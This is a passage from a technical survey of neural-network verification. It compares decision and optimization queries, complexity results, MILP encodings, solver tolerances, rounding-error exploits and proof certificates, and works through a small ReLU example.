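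Local search accounts for these small numbers. Without it, a verifier starting from an output of 0 could return witnesses that only just meet each threshold, at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.66, and then answer "no" at 0.67. That makes 67 queries, the formula's maximum, against seven for bisection. The worst case grows in proportion to 1/δ, while bisection's grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. In practice, Dutta and colleagues saw few iterations on most random networks. With δ = 10⁻³, the average for each network size ranged from 2 to 24, though one network took 407.

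### Starting intervals and parallel queries

Unlike upward search, bisection needs an upper bound to start. Interval arithmetic or any other sound method can supply it, and the bound can be loose because doubling the length of the interval adds only one query. For example, bisection could start from the steering range of −40 to 80 degrees, which Strong and colleagues consider too wide to be informative, and reduce it to less than a hundredth of a degree in 14 queries. The bound must be correct, because if u is below M, every query returns "yes" and the search converges to u instead of M.

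MarabouBin, the bisection program by Strong and colleagues, calls the verifier to find an upper bound before it starts bisecting. For smallest-perturbation problems, it already has both bounds, zero and the largest permitted radius, so it starts at the midpoint. Strong and colleagues chose not to check first whether the full region contains a failure, because they expected that query to take a lot of computation, and finding a failure at a smaller radius makes it unnecessary.

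With several processors, a user can test several thresholds at once. Testing s evenly spaced thresholds divides the interval into s + 1 equal parts, and the answers identify the part that contains the optimum. With three thresholds per round, shrinking the interval [0, 1] to a length below 1/100 takes four rounds instead of the seven needed with one threshold per round, but it uses up to 12 queries instead of seven. Some of these queries can stop early because a "yes" at 1/2 also settles the threshold 1/4, and a "no" at 1/2 settles 3/4.

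### Linear and binary search in optimization modulo theories

Solvers for *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) decide whether a logical formula has a solution. The formula joins statements such as linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". A ReLU neuron can be written this way, with its two phases joined by "or". *Optimization modulo theories* (OMT) is the problem of finding the best solution of such a formula. Sebastiani and Tomasi added OMT to the SMT solver MathSAT. They minimize, so the directions below are reversed.

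The simplest approach is to ask repeatedly for a solution better than the last. Sebastiani and Tomasi explain that the solver may then keep returning the same combination of true and false statements, each time with a slightly better value. On the small network, it might find x = 0.5, then 0.6, then 0.65, all with only h₁ active. Their solver instead uses linear programming to compute the best value for the combination it has just found, then asks for a strictly better one. No combination can appear twice, and there are finitely many, so the search ends with the exact optimum. Researchers call this *linear search* because it advances one solution at a time. On the small network, the solver finds x = 0.5 and computes 2/3 as the best value for that combination. It then asks for a value above 2/3, and the answer "no" proves that M = 2/3. Upward search is nearly the same but demands an improvement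 of δ, so it stops with a small gap.

*Binary search* places the threshold between the best value found and the upper bound. Over the real numbers it may never finish. Suppose the maximum is 2/3, the solver has already found it, and the upper bound is 1. The queries at 5/6, 3/4, 17/24 and so on all return "no", and each halves the remaining range without closing it. Sebastiani and Tomasi compare this to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. To avoid it, they follow every "no" with one step of linear search. After the "no" at 5/6, that step asks for any value above 2/3, and the resulting "no" ends the search. In their tests the extra step added no significant overhead. Masina and Sebastiani (2025), in *Exploiting Partial Assignments in Optimization Modulo Theories*, also state that binary search must be mixed with linear steps to guarantee that it terminates on continuous problems.

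Binary search usually makes far fewer solver calls than linear search, but Sebastiani and Tomasi argue that it is not obviously faster. A "no" typically takes much longer than a "yes", because the solver has to rule out every combination instead of finding one that works. A higher threshold helps the solver discard combinations earlier, so either method can be faster. They therefore also propose an adaptive rule, which takes the improvement in the best value from the last step of each kind and divides it by the number of conflicts (dead ends in the solver's search) in that step. The solver takes a binary step when the binary ratio is higher, except after a "no", when it must take a linear step.

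Linear search also depends on how much each linear program covers. Masina and Sebastiani observe that solvers usually fix the truth of every statement in the formula, including some that the solution doesn't need. In one of their examples, restated as maximizing 2x, the maximum is 6 when every statement is fixed. Dropping one unnecessary constraint raises it to 8, and dropping another raises it to 12, the true optimum. On their benchmarks, dropping such constraints could shorten the search and improve the best solution found within a time limit. A ReLU network probably has fewer constraints to drop, since the formula needs a phase for every unstable neuron.

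*Generalized Optimization Modulo Theories* (2024) describes both strategies with one set of rules, with binary search splitting the range of better values and linear search leaving it whole. A solver following these rules can switch between the two at any point. Exact arithmetic is a larger obstacle for neural networks. Strong and colleagues note that OMT solvers compute with exact real numbers, which reportedly scales poorly compared with floating-point methods.

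### Timeouts and unequal queries

If the seventh query in the example had timed out, the interval would still be valid, but it would be [21/32, 43/64], twice as long as with an answer. Repeating the query at the same midpoint only makes sense with more time or a different verifier, though another threshold inside the interval may be easier. Treating a timeout as a "no" would be a mistake because it can exclude the true maximum M. At the fifth query, for example, it would lower the upper end to 21/32, which is less than M.

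The results available from an interrupted search depend on its method. Linear search and upward search can both return the best value found so far, but neither proves a new upper bound until its last query, so a user who stops early may have an excellent input but no useful guarantee. Bisection usually improves both the lower and upper bounds as it runs.

The number of queries is also a poor guide to total time. Suppose that a "yes" takes one second and a "no" takes 100. The bisection makes seven queries, with four "yes" answers and three "no" answers, and takes 304 seconds. The upward search without local improvement makes 67 queries, but only one is a "no", so it takes 166 seconds. Real query times are less regular, because they also depend on how close the threshold is to M and on how much earlier work the verifier can reuse. When a "no" takes much longer than a "yes", a threshold below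 the midpoint may be better because it makes a "yes" more likely, although that "yes" removes less of the interval.

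## What complexity theory says about the two forms

Bisection replaces one optimization query with a series of decision queries, but it does not determine how hard each query is. Complexity theory measures hardness by how running time grows with the length of a problem's description, here the number of bits needed to write down the network, the region and the threshold. An algorithm counts as efficient if a polynomial in that length, such as its square or cube, bounds its running time on every problem.

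*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm. *NP* is the class in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, though finding the certificate may take far longer. *Co-NP* is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, so an efficient algorithm for it would solve all of NP efficiently. It is *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. *Co-NP-hard* and *co-NP-complete* are defined the same way for co-NP.

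If P and NP differ, as most researchers expect, no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm. The question was still open in June 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) discussed whether AI might settle it, so proving that a problem is NP-hard does not yet rule out an efficient algorithm.

### Finding an input above a threshold

The obvious certificate for a "yes" to a decision query is the witness. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) claimed on this basis that the problem is NP-complete in *Reluplex*, the paper that introduced the verifier of that name. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) pointed out that a witness is a list of real numbers and that the proof didn't limit how many digits they need. They instead used a certificate that gives a phase for every neuron. The checker solves the linear program for that pattern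 and compares the result with t. This supplies the missing limit, because a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution of polynomial length. In the small network at t = 1/2, the pattern "h₁ active, h₂ inactive" is a certificate because its linear program gives 2/3.

To show that the query is NP-hard, both papers translate *3-SAT* into a network. A 3-SAT formula has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each joining three variables, some of them negated, with "or". The question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the translation has to force them to the two ends. Katz and colleagues' device for this fails, because it also accepts x = 1/2. Sälzer and Lange repair it, and they also give a version with one hidden layer and one output. For n variables, each an input between 0 and 1, the output is

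f(x) = Σ |xᵢ − 1/2| − Σ ReLU(1 − s).

The first sum runs over the variables, and two neurons compute each absolute value. The second runs over the clauses, and s is the sum of xᵢ for each plain variable in the clause and 1 − xᵢ for each negated one. The first sum reaches n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1, and each false clause then lowers the output by 1. The output can therefore reach n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

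If the formula is unsatisfiable and the three variables in each clause are different, M is at most n/2 − 1. Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 leaves some clause false. Before rounding, that clause's s equals D, the total distance its three inputs move. Those inputs lower the first sum by D, and the clause subtracts at least 1 − D, so the total reduction is at least 1. A decision query at t = n/2 − 1/2 therefore decides whether the formula is satisfiable.

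Checking whether f(x) ≤ t holds on the whole region is co-NP-complete, because the answer is always the opposite of the answer to the decision query. This gives a theoretical reason for the imbalance between the two answers. A "yes" to the decision query always has a short certificate, but if NP and co-NP differ, as most researchers also expect, some true properties have no short proof in any format. The machine-checkable proofs that the competition's organisers want would then be very long for some networks.

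### Computing the exact maximum

M equals t if some input gives an output of at least t, which is an NP condition, and no input gives more than t, which is a co-NP condition. Problems that combine an NP condition with a co-NP condition in this way make up the class *DP*.

The exact question is also as hard as any problem in DP. Suppose we build the network above for each of two 3-SAT formulas that share no variables. Replacing each output f with ReLU(f − n/2 + 1) makes its maximum 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it isn't. If a and b are the new outputs for the first and second formulas, the maximum of a + 2b is 1 exactly when the first formula is satisfiable and the second is not. Deciding whether a pair of formulas meets this condition is a standard DP-complete problem.

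Computing M gives a number instead of a yes or no, so it belongs to a class of functions. This class, FP^NP, contains the functions that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute if it can also ask polynomially many NP questions. M has polynomially many bits, so the exact search of the previous section can compute it with polynomially many decision queries. Conversely, computing M once answers the decision query at any threshold.

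The two forms are therefore equivalent up to a polynomial number of calls. If P equals NP, both have efficient algorithms, and otherwise neither does. They can still require different amounts of computation on a given network. The polynomial number of calls was more than a million in the estimate for an ACAS Xu network, while a user with one threshold in mind needs only one call, and that threshold may be far from M.

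### Approximating the maximum

Approximating a maximum M ≥ 0 within a factor of c means finding a value v with M/c ≤ v ≤ M. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that this is hard for every factor, however large. They credit the NP-hardness to earlier work and add that the problem stays hard when the network has few inputs.

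An approximation v within any factor of M shows whether M is positive, because v must be 0 when M = 0 and positive when M > 0. So computing v is at least as hard as deciding whether any input gives a positive output.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that deciding whether a network's output is positive for some input is NP-complete, even with a single hidden layer. They start from the problem of whether the vertices of a graph with positive and negative edge weights can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input per vertex, and its output is the sum of w·|xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges, where w is the edge's weight. Setting the inputs to 1 in one group and 0 in the other gives the total weight between the groups. For any other input,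 the output is a combination of such totals with non-negative coefficients, so the output is positive somewhere exactly when some split has a positive total.

Shrinking the region doesn't make the problem easier for these networks. Without added constants, halving every input halves the output, so if any input produces a positive output, inputs arbitrarily close to zero do too. Froese, Grillo and Skutella shift the network to extend the result to every fixed threshold and every region with some interior, however small. The neurons in these networks all switch at the same central point, so they stay unstable even in a smaller region, which would ordinarily fix the phases of many neurons.

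An additive tolerance is different, because an estimate of 0.001 that may be off by 0.01 does not determine the sign of M. The difficulty of computing such an estimate depends on the scale of the output. In the small network, the interval bound of 1 is 1/3 above M, so a user who accepts an error of 1/3 needs no search. But no fixed tolerance makes the problem easy for all networks. In the 3-SAT network, the values of M for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas differ by at least 1, so an estimate with an error below 1/2 tells them apart. Multiplying the output weights by a large enough constant widens this difference, so the same argument applies to any larger tolerance.

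### Networks with few inputs

Some verification problems have very few inputs. The steering study by Ghalan and colleagues, for example, varies a single number, the strength of the fog or low sun. For such problems, it can be practical to list all the network's linear pieces and solve one linear program on each.

Suppose the network has d inputs and ℓ layers, including ℓ − 1 hidden layers with at most n neurons each. Every neuron in the first hidden layer switches phase along a hyperplane, the d-dimensional equivalent of a line in the plane, and n hyperplanes divide the space into at most about nᵈ cells. Each later hidden layer divides every cell again in the same way, so the total is at most about n^((ℓ−1)d), which is polynomial in n when d and ℓ are fixed. Froese and colleagues prove that the method can answer decision queries and compute the exact maximum over a polytope in time roughly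 equal to this number multiplied by a polynomial.

The number of cells is far below the number of conceivable phase patterns but can still be enormous. In the five-dimensional input space of an ACAS Xu network, the first layer's 50 hyperplanes create at most 2,369,936 cells. All six hidden layers together create at most about 2 × 10³⁸ cells, compared with about 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns.

Froese and colleagues show that, even with one hidden layer, an algorithm is unlikely to avoid having d in the exponent of its running time. To avoid this, d would have to affect only a factor multiplied by a fixed power of the problem's length. They take a graph whose vertices have k colours and ask whether it contains a *clique*, a set of vertices all joined to one another, with one vertex of each colour. Their network has k inputs, and the value of each input selects a vertex of one colour. The output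 gains up to 1 for each input that matches a vertex and up to 1 for each pair of selected vertices joined by an edge. For three colours, the maximum is 6 if the clique exists and at most 5 if not. Such an algorithm would therefore find small cliques quickly, which researchers consider unlikely.

The paper bounds the exponent from below by assuming the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*. This conjecture, stronger than P ≠ NP, states that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes exponential time, with an exponent at least proportional to n. Under this assumption, for any fixed depth, the exponent in the time for a decision query must grow at least in proportion to d, and the same holds for approximating M within any factor. For a fixed number of inputs, the exponent must grow at least in proportion to ℓ. Enumeration is "essentially optimal" in this sense. The result still allows a method that takes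 the square root of enumeration's time, and Froese and colleagues leave open whether such a saving is possible.

Deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input, if the number of layers is not limited. In the proof, the first layers decode the input into a string of digits, each digit identifies a variable to set to true, and the remaining layers evaluate a formula.

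### Random noise in the weights

The networks in these proofs have carefully chosen weights, such as weights that make every neuron switch at the same point. The hardness might depend on such coincidences and disappear if the weights were slightly irregular. The simplex method for linear programs behaves similarly, since it can be very slow on specially built problems but takes polynomial time on average once random noise is added to them.

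Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, tests this idea for networks. An adversary chooses any network, and then every weight and added constant receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Each noisy value is rounded to a fixed number of binary digits and limited to the range from −2 to 2. The noise does not affect the region or the threshold. The running time is averaged over the noise for the worst network the adversary could choose.

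The theorem concerns σ = 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, and networks whose original weights lie between −1 and 1. In this setting, no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial average running time for every choice of network, unless NP is contained in *BPP*, the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most researchers think NP is not contained in BPP. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and at most three inputs to each neuron.

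The proof needs a gap larger than the effect of the noise. The 3-SAT network described earlier may have a gap of only 1, even when the network is large, and noise in thousands of weights could exceed that. Soltanalian instead starts from a known result that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. For m clauses, the resulting network has M = m/3 in the first case and M ≤ 3m/10 in the second, so a threshold of 19m/60 is at least m/60 away from M in both cases. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at this noise level it reaches m/60 with probability at most e^(−m/8). A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore tell the two kinds of formula apart with high probability.

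Because of the same gap, an estimate with an additive error below m/60, which is 5% of the larger maximum, is enough to separate the two cases.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee that small random irregularities make exact verification fast. Methods could still be fast on networks with few inputs or few unstable neurons, and Soltanalian says the theorem does not predict running times for networks trained on real data.

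### One trained network

All these results describe how the worst-case running time grows with the size of the network. They don't predict how long a single query will take, with one network, one region and often one threshold. Katz and colleagues made the same distinction when they reported that the problem is NP-complete. They expected poor worst-case performance, but their verifier still proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks because its search could skip many of the neurons.

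The number of unstable neurons is a better guide to how hard a query is than the size of the network. Sälzer and Lange note that the decision problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded, and neurons with a fixed phase don't count towards this bound. If the region leaves ten neurons unstable in a network of 300, solving at most 1,024 linear programs answers either query exactly. With 100 unstable neurons, the limit is about 10³⁰ linear programs, although a good solver may discard almost all of them without solving them.

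A user also can't tell from the complexity classes which form will be faster. That depends partly on the threshold. On the small network, interval arithmetic alone is enough to answer the decision query at t = 5/4, whereas exact optimization requires proving that no output exceeds 2/3.

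## Mixed-integer programs with and without an objective

A network with 100 unstable neurons has too many phase patterns to solve a linear program for each one, but a solver can search all the patterns within a single problem. A *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU network, each unstable neuron gets a *binary variable*, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. Yes-or-no checks and exact output bounds can both use this description of the network. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) describes earlier verifiers as building constraints for the network, then either checking whether the constraints have a solution or computing an optimal value over them.

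### The big-M encoding

Let s be a neuron's input and h = ReLU(s) its output, and suppose that l ≤ s ≤ u on the region, with l < 0 < u. The usual encoding is

h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ s − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ s. Together with h ≥ s it gives h = s, and h ≥ 0 then requires s ≥ 0, so the neuron is active. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0. Together with h ≥ 0 it gives h = 0, and h ≥ s then requires s ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive. The remaining inequality, h ≤ u in the active phase and 0 ≤ s − l in the inactive phase, holds anyway. The name *big-M* comes from the constants, here u and −l, which must be large enough to switch off an inequality in the phase where it should not apply.

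In the small network, the first neuron's input, x, lies between −1 and 1, and the second's, 3x − 2, lies between −5 and 1, so the full encoding is as follows.

| Part | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Region | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
| First neuron | h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x, h₁ ≤ a₁, h₁ ≤ x + 1 − a₁ |
| Second neuron | h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ 3x − 2, h₂ ≤ a₂, h₂ ≤ 3x − 2 + 5(1 − a₂) |
| Phases | a₁ and a₂ are each 0 or 1 |

For a decision query, we add the constraint h₁ − h₂ ≥ t and give the solver a constant objective, such as 0. Any solution contains a witness x, and if there is no solution, the answer is "no". For an optimization query, we leave the output unconstrained and maximize h₁ − h₂. Linear programs do not allow strict inequalities, so for the decision query we check whether the output can be at least t instead of greater than t, which changes the answer only at t = M.

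### One relaxation, three thresholds

A solver starts by dropping the whole-number restrictions, so that a₁ and a₂ can take any value from 0 to 1. The result is a *relaxation*, an ordinary linear program that allows everything the network can do and some things it can't. Its maximum is therefore an upper bound on M.

In the small network, adding h₁ ≤ a₁ and h₁ ≤ x + 1 − a₁ gives h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. The maximization pushes h₂ down to the larger of 0 and 3x − 2. The largest relaxed output at x is then

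(x + 1)/2 − max(0, 3x − 2),

which peaks at x = 2/3 with the value 5/6. There a₁ is 5/6, so the first neuron is neither active nor inactive. Running the real network at x = 2/3 gives 2/3.

Solving a single linear program therefore gives 2/3 ≤ M ≤ 5/6. These bounds are enough to answer "no" at t = 0.9, because 5/6 is less than 0.9, and "yes" at t = 1/2, with x = 2/3 as the witness. The relaxation does not settle t = 3/4, so the solver has to continue, typically by treating a₁ = 0 and a₁ = 1 as separate cases.

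The decision version proves the same "no" at t = 0.9, since the relaxation has no solution with an output of at least 0.9. In general, adding f ≥ t makes the relaxation infeasible exactly when its maximum is below t. The objective helps in finding a witness. At t = 1/2, with a constant objective, the linear program may return any x from 0 to 4/5. If it returns x = 0 with h₁ = 1/2, the network's actual output at that x is 0, so the solver has to keep searching.

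### Stopping an optimization early

During optimization, the solver keeps the best output found so far (the *incumbent*) and the lowest upper bound proved so far. The difference between them is the *optimality gap*. The objective gives every part of the search its own upper bound, so the solver can look first where the bound is highest and discard any part whose bound does not exceed the incumbent. With a constant objective, the solver can discard a part only by showing that it has no solution.

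A user who only wants to know whether the output can exceed t can still optimize the objective and stop once the incumbent exceeds t (yes) or the upper bound is at most t (no). With both stopping rules, the optimization is a decision procedure. At t = 3/4, it can finish without lowering the bound to 2/3.

Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver that many verifiers use, has a setting for each stopping rule. *BestObjStop* ends the run at the first solution whose objective is at least as good as a chosen value, and *BestBdStop* ends it when the proven bound is at least as good as a chosen value. Both are off by default, and both produce the same status code, so the calling program has to compare the incumbent and the bound with t to tell a "yes" from a "no". For the strict question, *BestObjStop* should be set slightly above t. Gurobi's *Parameter Groups* warns that the solver may not check a limit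 until well after passing it.

A third setting, *Cutoff*, makes the solver ignore solutions that are no better than a given value. Kostja Siefen explains in a Gurobi forum thread, *Terminate when upper bound of the incubent solution is lower than certain* (2016), that solutions equal to the value are also ignored, and that the solver returns a special status when no better solution can exist. Setting the cutoff to t therefore directly tests whether the maximum is strictly greater than t, apart from rounding, and lets the solver discard parts of the search with bounds below t before it finds an incumbent.

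### Bounds on hidden neurons

The encoding needs l and u for every neuron, and loose values weaken the relaxation. If we used −4 and 4 for the first neuron instead of −1 and 1, the encoding would still be correct when a₁ is a whole number, but the relaxation's bound on the output would rise from 5/6 to 7/3.

The tightest upper bound u on a neuron's input is the input's largest value on the region, and the tightest lower bound l is its smallest. Even a verifier that answers only yes-or-no questions about the output therefore solves many small optimization problems to find these bounds. MIPVerify, the verifier described in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017), first computes quick bounds for each neuron by interval arithmetic. If these show that the neuron is always active or always inactive, the neuron needs no binary variable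 and the verifier moves on. Otherwise, the verifier solves linear programs for tighter bounds. It thus starts with a yes-or-no question about each neuron, whether its input can cross zero, and the exact bounds matter only if the neuron turns out to be unstable.

For an ACAS Xu network, interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for the 50 neurons in the first hidden layer, because the inputs vary independently. Bounding the other 250 neurons may take up to 500 linear programs. Computing bounds can take most of the verification time. On one image classifier trained to be robust, it took MIPVerify an average of 3.44 of its 3.52 seconds per image. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds for all possible images instead of only the permitted changes to one image, the main search took 56 seconds on average instead of 0.08.

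Keeping l and u separate also helps. Tjeng and colleagues note that several earlier encodings, including one by Dutta and colleagues, use the larger of −l and u in place of both. For the second neuron of the small network, this constant is 5, so the relaxation allows h₂ to reach 3, although its true maximum is 1.

The threshold can tighten the bounds. At t = 3/4, the relaxation allows an output of at least t only for x between 1/2 and 7/10. Any counterexample would lie in this range, where the first neuron is always active, so the solver can replace h₁ with x. The relaxation's maximum then falls to 2/3, which is below t, so the answer is "no" and the solver doesn't need to split the problem. An optimization can use its incumbent the same way, by searching only for inputs that could match or beat it. With an incumbent of 2/3, x must be at least 1/3, and the bound again falls to 2/3. However,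 an optimization must first find a good incumbent, while a decision query has its threshold from the start.

### Tighter constraints for neurons with several inputs

*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, by Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, shows that the big-M encoding is as tight as possible for a neuron with a single input. Its relaxation is the *convex hull* of the ReLU's graph, the smallest convex set that contains the graph. Both neurons in the small network have a single input, so encoding each neuron separately in a different way would not lower the bound of 5/6.

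Neurons with several inputs are different, because the big-M constraints use only the weighted sum s and ignore which inputs produced it. Anderson and colleagues give the example of h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) with both inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the weighted sum is −0.5 and the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows h = 0.25 with a = 0.5. Their method adds the constraint

h ≤ x₂ − a/2.

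If the neuron is active, the constraint holds because h = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 and x₁ is at most 1. If the neuron is inactive, the constraint only requires that x₂ not be negative. At the point in question, it requires h ≤ −0.25, which rules out a = 0.5. Without such constraints, the error can be arbitrarily large. For a neuron that sums an even number n of inputs between −γ and γ, the error can reach at least nγ/2.

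Each subset of the neuron's inputs gives one such constraint, so there are far too many to write down. But Anderson and colleagues prove that the solver can find the most violated constraint in time proportional to the number of inputs, so it can add constraints only when the current relaxed solution violates them.

They tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits by maximizing a wrong label's lead over the right one, with 100 problems and a limit of 30 minutes. The geometric mean of the running times, which limits the influence of a few very slow runs, fell from 1,233 seconds with the ordinary encoding and Gurobi's default settings to 174 seconds. On a second network, trained to have many weights near zero, the mean fell from 994 to 14 seconds. These runs aimed for the exact maximum, although a bound below zero would have been enough to prove robustness, so the results don't measure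 how much the extra constraints speed up a decision query.

### Fewer binary variables

In the relaxation of the small network, the second neuron took its correct value without needing a₂. Its output weight is negative, so maximizing f lowers h₂ to the larger of 0 and 3x − 2, which is ReLU(3x − 2). Therefore a₂ is unnecessary when maximizing f, while minimizing f requires a₂ but not a₁.

Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, turn this observation into a general encoding. They write ReLU(s) as (s + |s|)/2 and drop the binary variable for every neuron in the last hidden layer where optimizing the objective already makes the value of |s| exact. They claim that this halves the number of binary variables in that layer, counting the minimization and the maximization together. The small network needs two instead of four. For the maximization alone, the encoding removes one binary variable for each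 unstable neuron in that layer with a negative output weight, which may be all of the unstable neurons or none.

The saving also applies to a decision query. Xu and colleagues summarize their rules by saying that absolute values in constraints always need binary variables, but their proof concerns equations, and the output constraint here is the inequality h₁ − h₂ ≥ t. If a solution has h₂ too large, lowering it to its true value only raises the output, so x is still a witness.

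Xu and colleagues also claim that, if P ≠ NP, no complete encoding can use fewer binary variables and the number in earlier layers cannot be reduced at all. This can't be true of every network. If all weights after the first hidden layer are zero or positive, minimizing the output pushes every neuron down to its true value, so the problem needs no binary variables. P ≠ NP also doesn't seem to imply such an exact count, since a program with half as many binary variables can still take exponential time.

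The verifier LayerABS treats each layer in turn as if it were the last while computing the bounds on its neurons, so that it can use the saving in earlier layers. This suits bound tightening well because each neuron needs both a minimum and a maximum.

Xu and colleagues compared the new encoding with the standard one on ten networks, with 100 images each and a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. The new encoding solved between one and six more images per network and reduced the average time by 1.8% to 23.5%. They also report a larger reduction of up to 34.4%, but this figure leaves out timeouts, so the two averages do not cover the same images. On seven hard problems with a longer limit, the new encoding was between 1.3 and 2.6 times as fast. Inside LayerABS, which first settles many images by methods that need less computation, the average time fell by only 2.8% to 8.6%. The paper's formulas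 for both encodings use a single constant for −l and u, so the gain might differ with separate bounds.

### Tolerances near the threshold

MILP solvers use floating-point arithmetic and accept small errors. Gurobi's *Parameter Groups* (version 13) lists separate settings for how far a solution may violate a constraint, how far a binary variable may be from a whole number, and how large the final optimality gap may be.

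If t is above M by less than the tolerance on constraints, the decision version may return a false witness, which can be detected by running the network on it. The tolerance on binary variables can cause larger errors when the constants are large. Suppose u = 10,000 and the solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero. The constraint h ≤ u·a then allows an "inactive" neuron to output 0.1. This is probably how the large constants in Bunel and colleagues' 2017 experiments made false counterexamples appear feasible. Tight bounds on the neurons therefore make the answers more accurate as well as faster to find.

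The optimality gap can leave a "no" unproved. By default, Gurobi 9 accepts a solution as optimal once the relative gap, which is the difference between the upper bound and the incumbent divided by the incumbent's absolute value, is at most 0.0001. For the small network, it could stop with an incumbent of 0.66667 and an upper bound of 0.66673. At t = 0.6667 the correct answer is "no", but the run has not proved it because the upper bound is still above t. A program that compared the reported optimum with t would wrongly treat the "no" as proved, so it has to compare the upper bound instead. The user may also need to set a smaller gap so that the run continues. A relative gap permits larger absolute errors for larger outputs, up to 0.1 when the incumbent is 1,000.

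### Rounding errors in a verified result

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradict MIPVerify's "robust" verdicts. They looked for images where the largest lead of any wrong label over the right one is just below zero, so that rounding when the network runs could push it above zero.

They started from an image that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened it, using bisection to find a brightness at which the result was about to change. The solver often became extremely slow when the brightness values on either side of the change were close together. They then bisected the threshold to within 10⁻⁷ to locate the worst input. Where MIPVerify could compute the optimum directly, they started this second bisection from an interval extending 3 × 10⁻⁶ on either side of it, to allow for solver errors. Finally, they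 made tiny random changes to the worst input and kept those that increased the wrong label's lead in the actual program.

Jia and Rinard tried 64 images on five implementations of the same kind of network layer, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found a permitted input that the running network misclassified. They succeeded on 32 of the 64 images with a fast method that has larger rounding errors, and on between 8 and 18 with each of the others. They chose the brightness of the images to make these failures likely, so these rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary "robust" verdict is wrong. The results do show that someone who can choose the input can exploit rounding errors.

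One precaution is to require a margin, for example by accepting a "no" only if the upper bound is well below t. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing unless the margin is known to exceed the error, and that a network can magnify its rounding errors by multiplying its scores by a large constant. Another option is an exact MILP solver that computes with fractions. Jia and Rinard note that this may be too slow, that the bounds on the neurons must also be exact, and that the result still applies only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic.

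### Certificates in exact fractions

A verifier can save computation by searching in floating-point arithmetic and checking only the final proof exactly. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes such a method. The proof of a linear program's bound is a list of non-negative multipliers, one for each constraint. Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results must give the claimed bound.

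For the bound of 5/6 on the small network, four constraints are enough.

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| h₁ − a₁ ≤ 0 | 1/2 |
| h₁ − x + a₁ ≤ 1 | 1/2 |
| 3x − h₂ ≤ 2 | 1/6 |
| −h₂ ≤ 0 | 5/6 |

The a₁ and x terms cancel in the sum, leaving h₁ − h₂ ≤ 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. Anyone can check this with fractions, without trusting the solver that found the multipliers.

The same numbers prove the "no" at t = 0.9. The decision version adds the constraint h₁ − h₂ ≥ 9/10, which combined with the bound gives 0 ≤ −1/15, a contradiction. The two kinds of proof differ when the threshold equals the maximum. In one of Gokavarapu's examples, the sum of two neurons' outputs must not exceed 1/2, which is exactly its maximum. A bound certificate proves this directly. The constraint "at least 1/2" cannot be refuted, because one input reaches 1/2, so Gokavarapu refutes "at least 7/12" instead.

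If the solver must split the problem, every part needs its own certificate. For example, at t = 3/4, one certificate can cover a₁ = 0 and another a₁ = 1. Gokavarapu proves that a contradiction between constraints on d variables needs at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers. This keeps each certificate short, but the number of parts can grow exponentially. The values of l and u also need certificates, which the method supplies in the same form. Gokavarapu's examples have only one or two neurons, and the paper has no runtime tests, so the method's runtime on a trained network is unknown.

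Exact certificates deal with errors in the solver and in the bounds on the neurons, but not with the last of Jia and Rinard's obstacles, rounding error in the program that runs the network. To cover that program, a user also needs a proven limit e on its rounding error, which depends on the implementation. The property then holds for the program if the certified upper bound is at most t − e. With an optimization query, the user can make this comparison after the solver finishes, for any implementation whose e is known, whereas a decision query has to use t − e as its threshold from the start.

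## Branch and bound with a fixed or a moving threshold

Many neural network verifiers use *branch and bound*, the same kind of search as a MILP solver, but adapt the rules for splitting the problem and choosing which part to examine next. The search computes a bound for each part and discards the parts that cannot affect the answer. Bunel and colleagues showed in 2017 that a single algorithm of this kind handles both decision and optimization queries. In a decision query, the search compares each bound with the fixed threshold t. In an optimization query, it compares each bound with the incumbent, which rises whenever the search finds a better output.

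### One algorithm for both queries

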